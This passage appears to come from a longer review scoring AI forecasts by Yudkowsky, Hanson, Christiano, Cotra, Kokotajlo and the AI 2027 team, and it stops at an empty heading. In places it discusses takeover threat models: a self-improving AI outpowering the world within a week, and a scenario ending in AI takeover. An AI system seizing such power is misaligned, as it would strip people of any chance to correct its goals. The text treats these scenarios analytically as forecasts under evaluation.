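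Nobody has built the nanotechnological machines Yudkowsky expected. He was only slightly more optimistic than Eric Drexler, who had popularised the technology and whom he cited as predicting it for 2015. Yudkowsky erred partly by trusting the field's leading enthusiast, so his case is an awkward example for people who recommend deferring to specialists.

Yudkowsky's plan set a target of 2005 to 2010 for building AI before nanotechnology arrived. He wrote that this was "not the most likely date", though critics sometimes treat it as a failed forecast. Without a special effort, he expected AI in 2020. Two years later, he did make a forecast in Yudkowsky's message *Re: Posthuman Politics* (2001). His probability curve for the Singularity peaked in 2008–2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020, assuming that world events went on more or less as usual and the Singularity Institute existed. Three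 months later, Yudkowsky's message *Re: When Singularity?* (2002) kept the range of 2005 to 2020 but gave 2008 to 2015 as the likelier part.

If he meant that the Singularity had less than a 5% chance of coming after 2020, a sceptic who gave that outcome 95% would have outscored him on this one forecast by at least log₂(0.95/0.05), or 4.2 bits. That moves even odds to about 19 to 1 in the sceptic's favour, which is more evidence than a hundred questions provide about most forecasters.

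He also changed his mind about who would build AI. The 1999 plan held that a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, and that it would take an industry and a large body of open-source volunteers. A note added after the institute's founding in 2000 replaced this with a private research team. Ben Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), quotes a prediction from 2001 that the team's AI would surpass humans "probably around 2008 or 2010". He also quotes a 2005 recruitment post in which Yudkowsky suggested that his latest theory of AI might let the project succeed with only a few people, as long as they were brilliant. On this question his first answer was closer to what happened. (The first plan had its own blind spot. It said that building a mind was not a matter of a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, which is a fair caricature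 of how companies later built large language models.)

The small-team plan led to Flare, a programming language. KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) reported that Yudkowsky considered existing tools for AI inadequate and thought an AI should be able to inspect and alter its own source code. Programmers would attach machine-readable notes to each piece of code, specifying what it must never do and how to test it. An AI too simple to understand a program could then change a piece at random, check that the change broke no rule, and keep the change if the code ran better. Yudkowsky's *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) called Flare "necessary", though not the whole of AI. The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) promised that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could, and described Python as near the limit of what plain text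 could do. The project failed, and most AI researchers now write in Python. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who followed Yudkowsky's mailing list from about 2003, recalled finding the premise ludicrous at the time and added that almost no work went into Flare.

Yudkowsky has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". The Sequences date from 2006 onwards, so the early predictions can't show that the methods he taught in them fail. Garfinkel thinks the predictions are still informative because Yudkowsky's earlier belief so closely resembled his later one. Both were confident minority views that a new technology would soon kill everyone. Garfinkel also points out that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he mainly explained why he had taken so long to see that AI might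 be dangerous, not why his forecasts had been wrong.

Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and says that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky, so the examples can't be used to estimate Yudkowsky's error rate. A bad forecast Yudkowsky made at 20 is also weak evidence of how well he reasons in his forties. The 2005 post is harder to discount, because he was about 26 at the time, the post falls outside the period he has disavowed, and he defended much the same picture of a small team three years later.

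### The debate with Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the future of AI in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias. They debated live at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. Their 2013 book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collects both exchanges, along with guest posts and a technical report in which Yudkowsky restated his case.

Yudkowsky thought AI would probably "go FOOM", meaning that at some point one AI system would become far more intelligent than anything else on Earth, over weeks or hours instead of years or decades. It would use each gain in intelligence to improve itself further. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for this scenario, in which a small programming team, much like the AI teams of 2008, would add a few deep insights to the published science and write a program clever enough to reprogram itself. Asked how large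 the jump could be, he suggested that economic output might plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, once the AI had nanotechnology.

His reasons came mostly from biology. Human genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte, so he thought the design of a mind couldn't be very long. The brain did not look especially complicated to him next to a computer operating system, and natural selection had produced human intelligence even though it is a simple process. He relied most on a comparison with chimpanzees. Their brains have nearly the same design as human ones, yet chimpanzees don't do better than people in any branch of science, so he concluded that a small change in design must sometimes make an enormous difference.

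Hanson also expected growth to speed up greatly, but across the whole economy. He thought useful technologies need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and that big insights are rare. He expected AI projects to trade with and copy from one another, so that none would get far ahead. He argued that humans dominate the planet because they have accumulated knowledge and passed it on since they acquired language, and that a group with slightly better brains, left alone in a forest, would still lose to everyone else.

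This disagreement affects how likely a catastrophe is. If one system can become more powerful than the rest of the world in a week, people get no second chance to fix its goals. Gradual improvement across many systems would give people years to notice problems, and no single system would be strong enough to take over.

### How 1a3orn scored it

Whether FOOM will happen is still unsettled, but Yudkowsky and Hanson made other predictions in their debate that readers can check. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn (2023) searched about 700 pages of the debate for them. Confining the search to one document was a sensible way to avoid picking only good or bad predictions, though 1a3orn skimmed the parts that seemed irrelevant and may have missed some.

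The scoring rule compared how surprised a believer in each view would have been by what happened. This is an informal version of counting bits of surprise, and the scorer has to supply the probabilities because neither man stated any for most of these questions. Much of the argument in the comments was about what someone who held each view in 2008 should have expected.

Since the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project had been entering facts about the world into a database by hand, linked so that a program could reason from them. Hanson thought the approach promising and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's contents. Yudkowsky thought it hopeless. He proposed replacing every English word in an AI's database with a random symbol and seeing what the AI could still do. He argued that a chess computer would play exactly as before, but the test would show that Cyc contained almost no knowledge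 of the world.

1a3orn sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc without hesitation, since modern language models use nothing from it and do far more. Hanson had partly retreated by 2011, when he allowed that Cyc might have the wrong content or format. One commenter thought 1a3orn's verdict was still too kind to Hanson. The commenter argued that if Hanson admired Cyc because he believed that intelligence requires careful engineering of many separate skills, his view implied that deep learning could not work at all, which is a much bigger mistake than misjudging one project. I think another of Hanson's arguments strengthens that objection. He argued that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best AI system so far should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it.

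 That is an argument from track record, and in this case it led him to the wrong answer.

**AI before brain emulation.** Hanson thought it slightly more likely that machine intelligence would first come from scanning a human brain and running the copy on a computer. Yudkowsky expected AI first. By 2023 AI was advancing quickly and brain emulation looked as distant as it had in 2008, so 1a3orn sides with Yudkowsky but counts it as a small win, because both men had stressed how uncertain they were. If Hanson had given AI a 45% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky 80%, for example, Yudkowsky would score about 0.8 bits better. Neither technology has yet arrived in the form they discussed.

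Yudkowsky doubted that one AI could pass its knowledge to another. The designs he saw at conferences had nothing in common. Even two AIs with the same design, he argued, would each form their own concept of an apple and build further thoughts on it that the other could not read. Hanson replied that new technologies always start out in many forms and then settle on a few standard ones, which makes sharing easier.

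1a3orn calls Hanson the clear winner. Most of the field has settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one purpose to another, and they can merge two image generators derived from the same model by averaging their weights.

This judgment drew the strongest objections. One commenter had expected it to favor Yudkowsky, and said that two language models had almost no way to exchange what they knew, apart from one training on the other's output. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has often argued against Yudkowsky's view of FOOM, also sided with Yudkowsky on this point. He wrote that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and throw away so much that even an observer with no theory should be surprised. Others answered that averaging works for language models too, but agreed that the models generally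 need a common starting point.

The two sides were counting different things. People often share trained networks, as Hanson's view suggests, but they rarely combine the knowledge of two networks trained separately, which is closer to what Yudkowsky said would be hard. A fair score is probably a narrow win for Hanson on whether designs would converge and no clear result on the rest.

Yudkowsky expected improvements in one AI project to stay there, because an AI could rewrite its own source code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI written differently. Hanson expected improvements to spread. 1a3orn judges Hanson entirely correct, because a better transformer helps with speech, images and text, and its inventors' competitors can use it too. A commenter objected that this misreads Yudkowsky, who was not discussing what happens when human researchers improve a published design.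 The objection is reasonable, but Yudkowsky had based his prediction on AI projects having completely incompatible designs, which is no longer the case.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most about how much AI depended on computing power rather than algorithms. Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's if somebody knew how to write it. He dismissed the forecasters Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who had based their dates for AI on when computers would match the brain's processing power. Hanson wrote less about hardware, but said that AI succeeds when it becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously".

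That is a good description of what followed. In 2012 the image recognition system AlexNet started the deep learning boom. It used a fairly old kind of neural network, made much larger than before by running it on graphics chips. 1a3orn reports that the compute used in machine learning then doubled about every six months until 2020, a roughly 65,000-fold increase over eight years. Someone who held Yudkowsky's view would have been extremely surprised, and 1a3orn considers this the most important of the predictions that can be clearly judged.

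Several commenters defended the role of algorithms. One compared sending modern chips back to 2008 with sending back only modern research papers, and thought the papers would have got people a long way on the hardware they had. Another recalled estimates that algorithms were improving faster than compute was growing. A third noted that a laptop can run a trained language model. 1a3orn replied that such models were much weaker than the best ones and could not go on learning. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky said that researchers use so much compute because of their own cognitive limits, not because computer science requires it.

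He may be right, since a claim about what an ideal programmer could do with an old desktop can't be settled until somebody does it. But his prediction about how people would actually build AI was wrong.

Hanson thought an AI would need the accumulated knowledge of civilisation, while Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could work most of it out again. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as a success for his view. Hanson replied that his own view had always allowed for narrow tools that could do this.

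1a3orn does not pick a winner. AlphaGo Zero favours Yudkowsky's view a little, but DeepMind needed human games to start training its StarCraft system, and companies train language models on a large fraction of everything people have written. Christiano would have judged Hanson the winner on this question, because the most useful systems of 2023 relied so heavily on imitating human experts. Since then, developers have done much more training in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers, which is closer to AlphaGo Zero's method. The evidence still modestly favours Hanson, because developers start this training from a model trained on human text.

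1a3orn declined to score one more candidate prediction. Yudkowsky later said that the success of GPT-3, a simple network that handles many subjects, showed that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own view had been. He remembered telling Hanson that humans design cars without a part of the brain devoted to car design. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky did say that somewhere between one and about ten insights separated the AI of the day from human-level AI. Whether GPT-4 came from a few insights or a hundred small refinements depends on what counts as an insight, and commenters disagreed about that too.

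1a3orn concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, on a small sample. Of the five clearer calls, three favour Hanson and two favour Yudkowsky. But 1a3orn says the question about sharing improvements mirrors the one about sharing knowledge. If they count as one question, the score is tied at two each, and Hanson's lead depends on how much more the compute question matters than Cyc. Some readers of the whole debate still think Yudkowsky did better. One reviewer of the post said that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people are still arguing about how it turned out after the results are in.

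1a3orn also concludes that Hanson's method worked better than Yudkowsky's. Hanson insisted on using ideas with a record of successful predictions, mostly from economics, while Yudkowsky built new theories to explain the evolution of the human brain and then applied them to computers. This conclusion is plausible, but it rests on the same handful of questions as the score.

The debate is also an odd test of the rationalist community, because Hanson and Yudkowsky were co-bloggers and shared many readers. A win for Hanson counts more against Yudkowsky, the community's most influential writer, than against the community as a whole. Moravec and Kurzweil are a better comparison because they were outside the community. They had said for years that hardware would determine how fast AI progressed, and on that question they were closer to the truth than Yudkowsky.

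### Rationalists who expected scale to matter

Other rationalist writers did see the importance of scale, and Branwen is the best example. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he argued that researchers already had most of what they needed. They could take a neural network design that works on many kinds of data and train ever larger versions on ever more data, and more sophisticated abilities would emerge without anyone programming them in.

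He was responding to GPT-3, which OpenAI had just described. Its design was similar to that of its predecessor, GPT-2, but it had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), over a hundred times as many. It could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had not directly trained it to do this.

Branwen explained why predicting text might produce something like reasoning. A network learning to guess the next word first learns which words are common, and then grammar, and these account for most of its early improvement. After that, it can improve only by learning things that matter less often, such as facts about the world, how to do a sum, or which suspect the clues in a detective story point to. The last small gains in prediction therefore require something like reasoning, and only a large network with a lot of training can reach them.

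The essay has held up well. For several years afterwards, the leading companies improved their models largely by training bigger ones, and Branwen was describing what was then a minority view among researchers. He deserves substantial credit for that, but comparing him with Yudkowsky or Hanson is uneven because he was writing twelve years after their debate began and had seen GPT-3. He also wasn't ahead of the people who built it. OpenAI researchers had published measurements in January 2020 of how performance improves with scale, and the company had spent heavily on the assumption that the trend would continue.

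Branwen also rejects the idea that scaling vindicated Hanson, and wrote in a reply to Garfinkel's essay that he was amazed anyone could think so. He argued that modern AI consists of simple, general programs a few dozen lines long, which replaced the many specialised systems Hanson had expected. He also argued that small differences between these programs produce large differences in ability, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Garfinkel agreed that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and about the need for many separate modules, but thought Hanson had been closer on compute and data.

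Both can be right, because each man was partly right about how AI would be built. The programs turned out to be short, as Yudkowsky's view suggests, but making them work took more hardware and human writing than he had thought necessary. A rationalist in 2010 who fully accepted either man's view would have been badly surprised by 2020.

### Whether a small team could still do it

None of these results rules out FOOM, because the sudden jump Yudkowsky predicted could still follow a long period of expensive, gradual progress. But such a period does make his particular scenario look less likely. Christiano has written that AI projects are now billion-dollar efforts, and that nine people taking over the world looks "even more improbable and crazy than it did then". He thinks the open question is whether a company worth $10 trillion could suddenly grow to $300 trillion. In one LessWrong exchange,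 he still gave about a 30% chance to the economy doubling in a single year without first having doubled over four years, and a 10–20% chance to something like the wilder world that Yudkowsky imagines.

Researchers can now begin to measure one part of the argument, the feedback loop. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself lets it find further improvements worth *k* times as much. The total gain from one initial improvement is then 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. The loop doubles the original gain when *k* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops it. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to pass that point, while Hanson thought no single system would do so on its own.

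Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. It found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is consistent with the 26% figure. If the work that Claude led had taken no time and everything else had gone on at the old pace, research would have sped up by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. A company can hand over a large share of its work to AI before the whole process gets much faster, because the remaining human work still takes time.

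This evidence supports one of Yudkowsky's expectations, that AI would take over part of the work of improving AI. It doesn't yet show an explosive loop of self-improvement, and the loop that exists runs inside a company with vast amounts of hardware and close competitors. Branwen has noted that rivals catch up quickly because the algorithms are so simple that people can understand most of an idea just by hearing it described. That makes a lead harder to keep, which is closer to Hanson's picture.

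The basement scenario still has defenders. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in 2025 that large language models will not lead to superintelligence, and that a different and much more efficient kind of AI probably will. His main evidence is the human brain, which learns to do science and run companies on far less power and data than a language model needs. He argues that if the brain's learning method is fairly simple, a small group could discover it, run it on modest hardware and go from unimpressive results to superintelligence before others noticed.

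The brain shows that an efficient learning method exists, but not that a small group will find it before large companies reach the same abilities by more expensive means. The companies would also be well placed to copy it, since they already have the chips and the engineers. The evidence from the past decade does little to undermine Byrnes's argument, because he expects language models to keep improving for a while and then fall short. For the same reason, their progress so far gives little support to his alternative. Yudkowsky was already making the argument about the brain in 2008, so it gives readers who found it unpersuasive then no new reason to accept it.

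## Dated forecasts and bets on AI progress

Yudkowsky's early forecasts of AI by about 2010 were wrong, and his debate with Hanson contained few numbers. From 2020 on, members of both communities published more forecasts with dates or probabilities. Some underestimated the pace of progress and others overestimated it. The forecasters or their colleagues did much of the grading.

### The olympiad bet

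In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected growth to speed up gradually, because a slightly worse version of any useful invention usually comes first. Yudkowsky thought that steady progress on one measure could still look sudden on the measures people care about. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The one-year rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, while the one-year rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

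Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a prediction that would resolve soon. Yudkowsky listed events that he considered likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, but these could take decades. They eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students write proofs for six hard problems over two days.

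*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms of a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky, made for credit as forecasters rather than for money. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at any of the four International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave 16% or more. The AI had to be built before the contest and keep to the time limits. Christiano had looked up past problems and medal thresholds before settling on his number, while Yudkowsky had spent less time on his.

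An AI system reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, but this did not meet the terms of the bet. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal results. DeepMind's system, a version of Gemini, solved five of the six problems within the time limit, and the olympiad's coordinators graded its proofs. A prediction market on the question then resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

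Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so he earned

log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. On its own, the result favours Yudkowsky by only 2 to 1, and he would have to win five such bets in a row to pass 20 to 1. Neither man could expect to learn much from the bet, since by their own estimates Yudkowsky's average gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, and Christiano's was about 0.04.

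Both men also thought a gold medal unlikely. A forecast of 50%, which requires no knowledge of the subject, would have scored 1.6 bits better than Yudkowsky's and 2.6 bits better than Christiano's.

Christiano gave several reasons in advance for not making too much of the result. It tested his intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. There was no trend to extrapolate, and few companies had invested in the problem, so a surprise would reveal little about whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods. Winning a medal depended a lot on luck too, because an AI had four attempts and needed only one set of problems that happened to suit a machine. Christiano first wrote that a gold medal should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, then moved this to a footnote and added that it would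 be reasonable not to update much either way. One commenter proposed multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by 1.05 instead.

He did expect a gold medal to change his mind about AI itself. He thought it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would move less if the AI won without being able to solve the hardest problems, and the 2025 systems did fail on the sixth problem, usually the hardest. (He had given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest one.)

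Like the debate with Hanson, the bet was between two insiders, so it is weak evidence of how the community compares with other people. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would have been on his side, but the remark made him uneasy because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view. Another commenter gave 30%. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions, one trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40%. A new market with few traders is a poor measure of opinion, but even a forecast of 40% would have scored 1.3 bits better than Yudkowsky's 16%. Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's and perhaps better than most academics' would have been, but probably worse than those of many people who were training neural networks.

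### Forecasts that were too slow

Professional forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley who works on AI safety, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on several standard tests. One was MATH, a set of school competition problems on which the best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters' median was 13% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025. Google's Minerva system reached 50% by the end of June 2022, about three years early. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they expected 57% by June 2022, and the best system scored 67.5%. Most of these forecasters belonged to neither community, so their errors don't count against the communities, but the errors do suggest that the low probabilities in the olympiad bet were ordinary for the time.

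The best-known slow forecast came from inside the AI safety community. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a report that put the median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that would bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains her method. She estimated how much computation the human brain does, and then how much compute it would take to train a neural network that does as much. The amount was enormous, so she estimated how soon better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make it feasible. She repeated this with several other biological "anchors" and averaged the results. The largest anchor, for all the brains in the history of animal evolution, was 10⁴⁵ calculations, compared with the roughly 10²³ OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

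Much of the report has held up well. In February 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* compared the report's assumptions with later data. Cotra was close on how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her large error was in algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms would let researchers get about 30% more out of the same compute each year, while the later estimate was 200%. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with how efficiently researchers use it, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she had assumed. Her anchors spanned roughly twelve orders of magnitude, a range that takes about 22 years to cover at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

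Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow test and might find it harder to make progress on a general task. Her caution was sensible, but it moved her estimate further from the truth. Later research found faster algorithmic progress on hard tasks than on easy ones. She had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

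A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested, less charitably, that social pressure may have more or less fixed the answer beforehand, and that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else to keep the conclusion respectable. This is hard to test. But in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a person familiar with Open Philanthropy at the time recalled that one of its other reports implied a significantly later date and another a significantly earlier one. This is weak evidence that the organisation didn't require a particular answer.

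By 2022, Cotra had moved her median forecast to 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson added AI's contribution to its own development and got 2043. In 2025, John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

None of these dates has arrived, so nobody can yet say that a median in the 2050s was wrong. But the growth rates that produced it can be checked, and one of those was badly wrong. The forecast also looks overconfident, because Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider likely. One reason, identified in 2022 by Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is that the model used single values for important growth rates instead of ranges.

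Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's date was too late. He expected researchers to discover a new approach to AI well before the 2050s if the existing one took that long. So far AI has advanced quickly without a new approach. His argument required only that deep learning succeed early or that something replace it, so he deserves some credit for expecting an earlier date, but less for thinking a replacement was more likely.

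### Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, fifteen months before the release of ChatGPT, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an imagined history of AI for each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote the most plausible 2022 he could think of, assumed that it had happened, and went on to 2023. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story, but said that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021 that had turned out better.

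| Year in the story | Claim | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | People pay for chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its paid version followed in early 2023 |
| 2023 | The largest models earn back their training costs within about a year | Broadly right; OpenAI's revenue reached about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips | Right, but US export controls came in late 2022 |
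| 2024 | Excitement about AI fades | Wrong |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong; most were late and the shortage got worse |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into political territories | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Meta's Cicero roughly managed this in 2022 |
| 2025 | Developers let models work for longer instead of making them bigger | Largely right |
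| 2026 | Assistants do useful work, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Right, though the number of users was too low |
| 2026 | Assistants play video games with their users | Wrong as a major product |

Kokotajlo's correct predictions about technology are impressive. He described models writing "notes-to-self" before answering, which developers now call chain of thought, and groups of models checking one another's work, now a common way to build AI agents. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had simply asked what the obvious next step would be after each development, and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. His projections of growth in model size came partly from Cotra's work.

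His forecasts about society were less accurate. He wrote that Mormons would create a separate "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email and payment systems, and that AI propaganda would paralyze Western politics. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though the propaganda might exist without anyone having measured it. He also overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical things take. He disagreed, pointing out that he had not expected self-driving cars and that people had adopted AI faster than he predicted.

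In February 2025, a LessWrong user spent about an hour checking the predictions for 2022 to 2024 in "What 2026 Looks Like". *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) rates 19 of 35 claims as totally correct. The yearly rows add up to 9 partly correct and 7 wrong, although the post's totals row lists 8 and 6. The share of totally correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, as one would expect for years further from the date of writing.

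The grader sometimes had to decide what counted as a prediction, and included "The hype is building" as one. The grader also listed the statement that companies would train no substantially bigger models in 2024 among Kokotajlo's most impressive successes. Collier listed it among the failures because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who was already working with Kokotajlo, commented on the draft, and the grader changed several scores afterwards. The grades aren't fully independent, though they may still be right.

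The State of AI Report has now graded its 2025 predictions: 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses. That brings its total to 33 hits out of 69, or 48%, against 54% for Kokotajlo. He was forecasting up to three years ahead and the report only one, which makes his score more impressive. But the report mostly predicted unusual events, while many of his claims described general trends, and some were easy. He gave no probabilities for individual claims, so nobody can score either record in bits.

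Scott Alexander, who had by then joined Kokotajlo's next project, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but listed the chip controls, Diplomacy and propaganda as exceptions. The praise is too strong, but the essay was unusual for 2021, when few people outside the field were forecasting that chatbots would become a large business within two years. Much of it would probably have seemed less surprising to the small group who already believed in scaling.

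The successes are also weaker evidence for Kokotajlo's longer-term view than they first appear. He later explained that in 2021 his median forecast for AGI had been about 2029, and that his unfinished chapter for 2027 ended with AI taking over. Many readers who thought AGI was more than twenty years away had found the published part reasonable. If people with short and long timelines expected roughly the same events up to 2026, those events are little evidence for one view over the other. Kokotajlo thinks those readers missed how close his scenario already was to a takeover in 2026.

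### AI 2027

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the sequel, AI 2027, in April 2025. In this scenario, AI agents improve gradually until early 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028.

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as its forecast. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Lifland said that the scenario's timing had been similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and other team members' medians were later. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning about an 80% chance of slower progress. On that reading, progress slower than the scenario wouldn't count as a failed forecast, and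 it is hard to see what would, short of a complete stall.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 part of AI 2027 themselves. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), they estimated how fast each measure had advanced compared with the scenario. For example, if the scenario has something happening ten months after publication and it takes twenty, the pace is 50%. They estimated that the quantitative measures overall had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

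The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 varied a lot. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI systems on fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best system scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. A follow-up review by the same team estimated the lead at two months at most.

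Other forecasters made some of the same errors. Respondents to a forecasting survey run by Lifland and others expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of two, so AI 2027's revenue forecast did well by comparison. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis of the survey by the research institute Epoch AI, found that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on the tests. The lower-than-predicted scores were therefore mild evidence against shorter timelines, but Epoch's analyst did not think they should change forecasters' views much overall.

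The largest shortfall was in "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up AI research and programming. After the scenario came out, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers were slower when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The AI Futures Project explained that, without this evidence, it had overestimated uplift in early 2025, and that uplift reached about the level it had estimated only in late 2025. So the poor grade partly reflects a mistake about how high uplift already was, rather than how fast it would grow.

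The overall grade depends on how the results are averaged. The 15 numerical predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of them concern compute, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead and got 58–66%. They used the lower result as their headline, which is somewhat reassuring given that they were grading their own predictions. Readers had more complaints about their judgment that most of the descriptive predictions were on pace. One noted that the scenario put no number on its claim that developers would "frequently" update their models. An article in the newsletter Second Thoughts also objected that the measures behind the 65% are far removed from what AI can do in real work.

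Critics have objected more strongly to the model behind the dates than to the story. The model relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would take. They said the modellers had ignored METR's own caveats and used invented inputs that made the results look more rigorous than they were. The team also shared a graph that, by mistake, did not match its own central forecast. The time horizon was advancing at 104% of the pace predicted in the forecast, but at 66% of the pace shown in the graph.

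A deeper problem is that the forecasts depend on whether progress is assumed to speed up. Suppose AI can do 16-hour tasks and this time horizon doubles every four months. At a constant rate, it reaches a working year of 2,000 hours after about 28 months and a working century after about 54. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches them after about 21 and 30 months, and becomes infinite after 40. A modest assumption that nobody can measure well can therefore move the date by years. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that the method had "huge weaknesses", including this one, and that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automating a programmer's job. Lifland's 2025 model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he used 2030 as his own median because he suspected the model was missing something. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

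In the same August update, the team estimated that progress since publication had run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as a central figure. The increase from 65% may not mean that progress sped up, because the two figures cover different predictions. For the new estimate, the team dropped the older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, where it had made one of its worst errors, and those for late-2025 compute, most of which had been on pace.

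The scenario's predictions for the middle of 2026 were less accurate than those for the beginning. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together and makes them a national priority, which does not appear to have happened. The leading company is also secure against major criminal groups and disloyal employees, a standard the team doubts Anthropic or OpenAI has reached. The biggest numerical error was in how much the public thinks about AI, which did not increase in the survey the team used. The team wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent to its members than a year before. That may be right, but forecasters tend to explain their misses this way.

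### How the expected dates have moved

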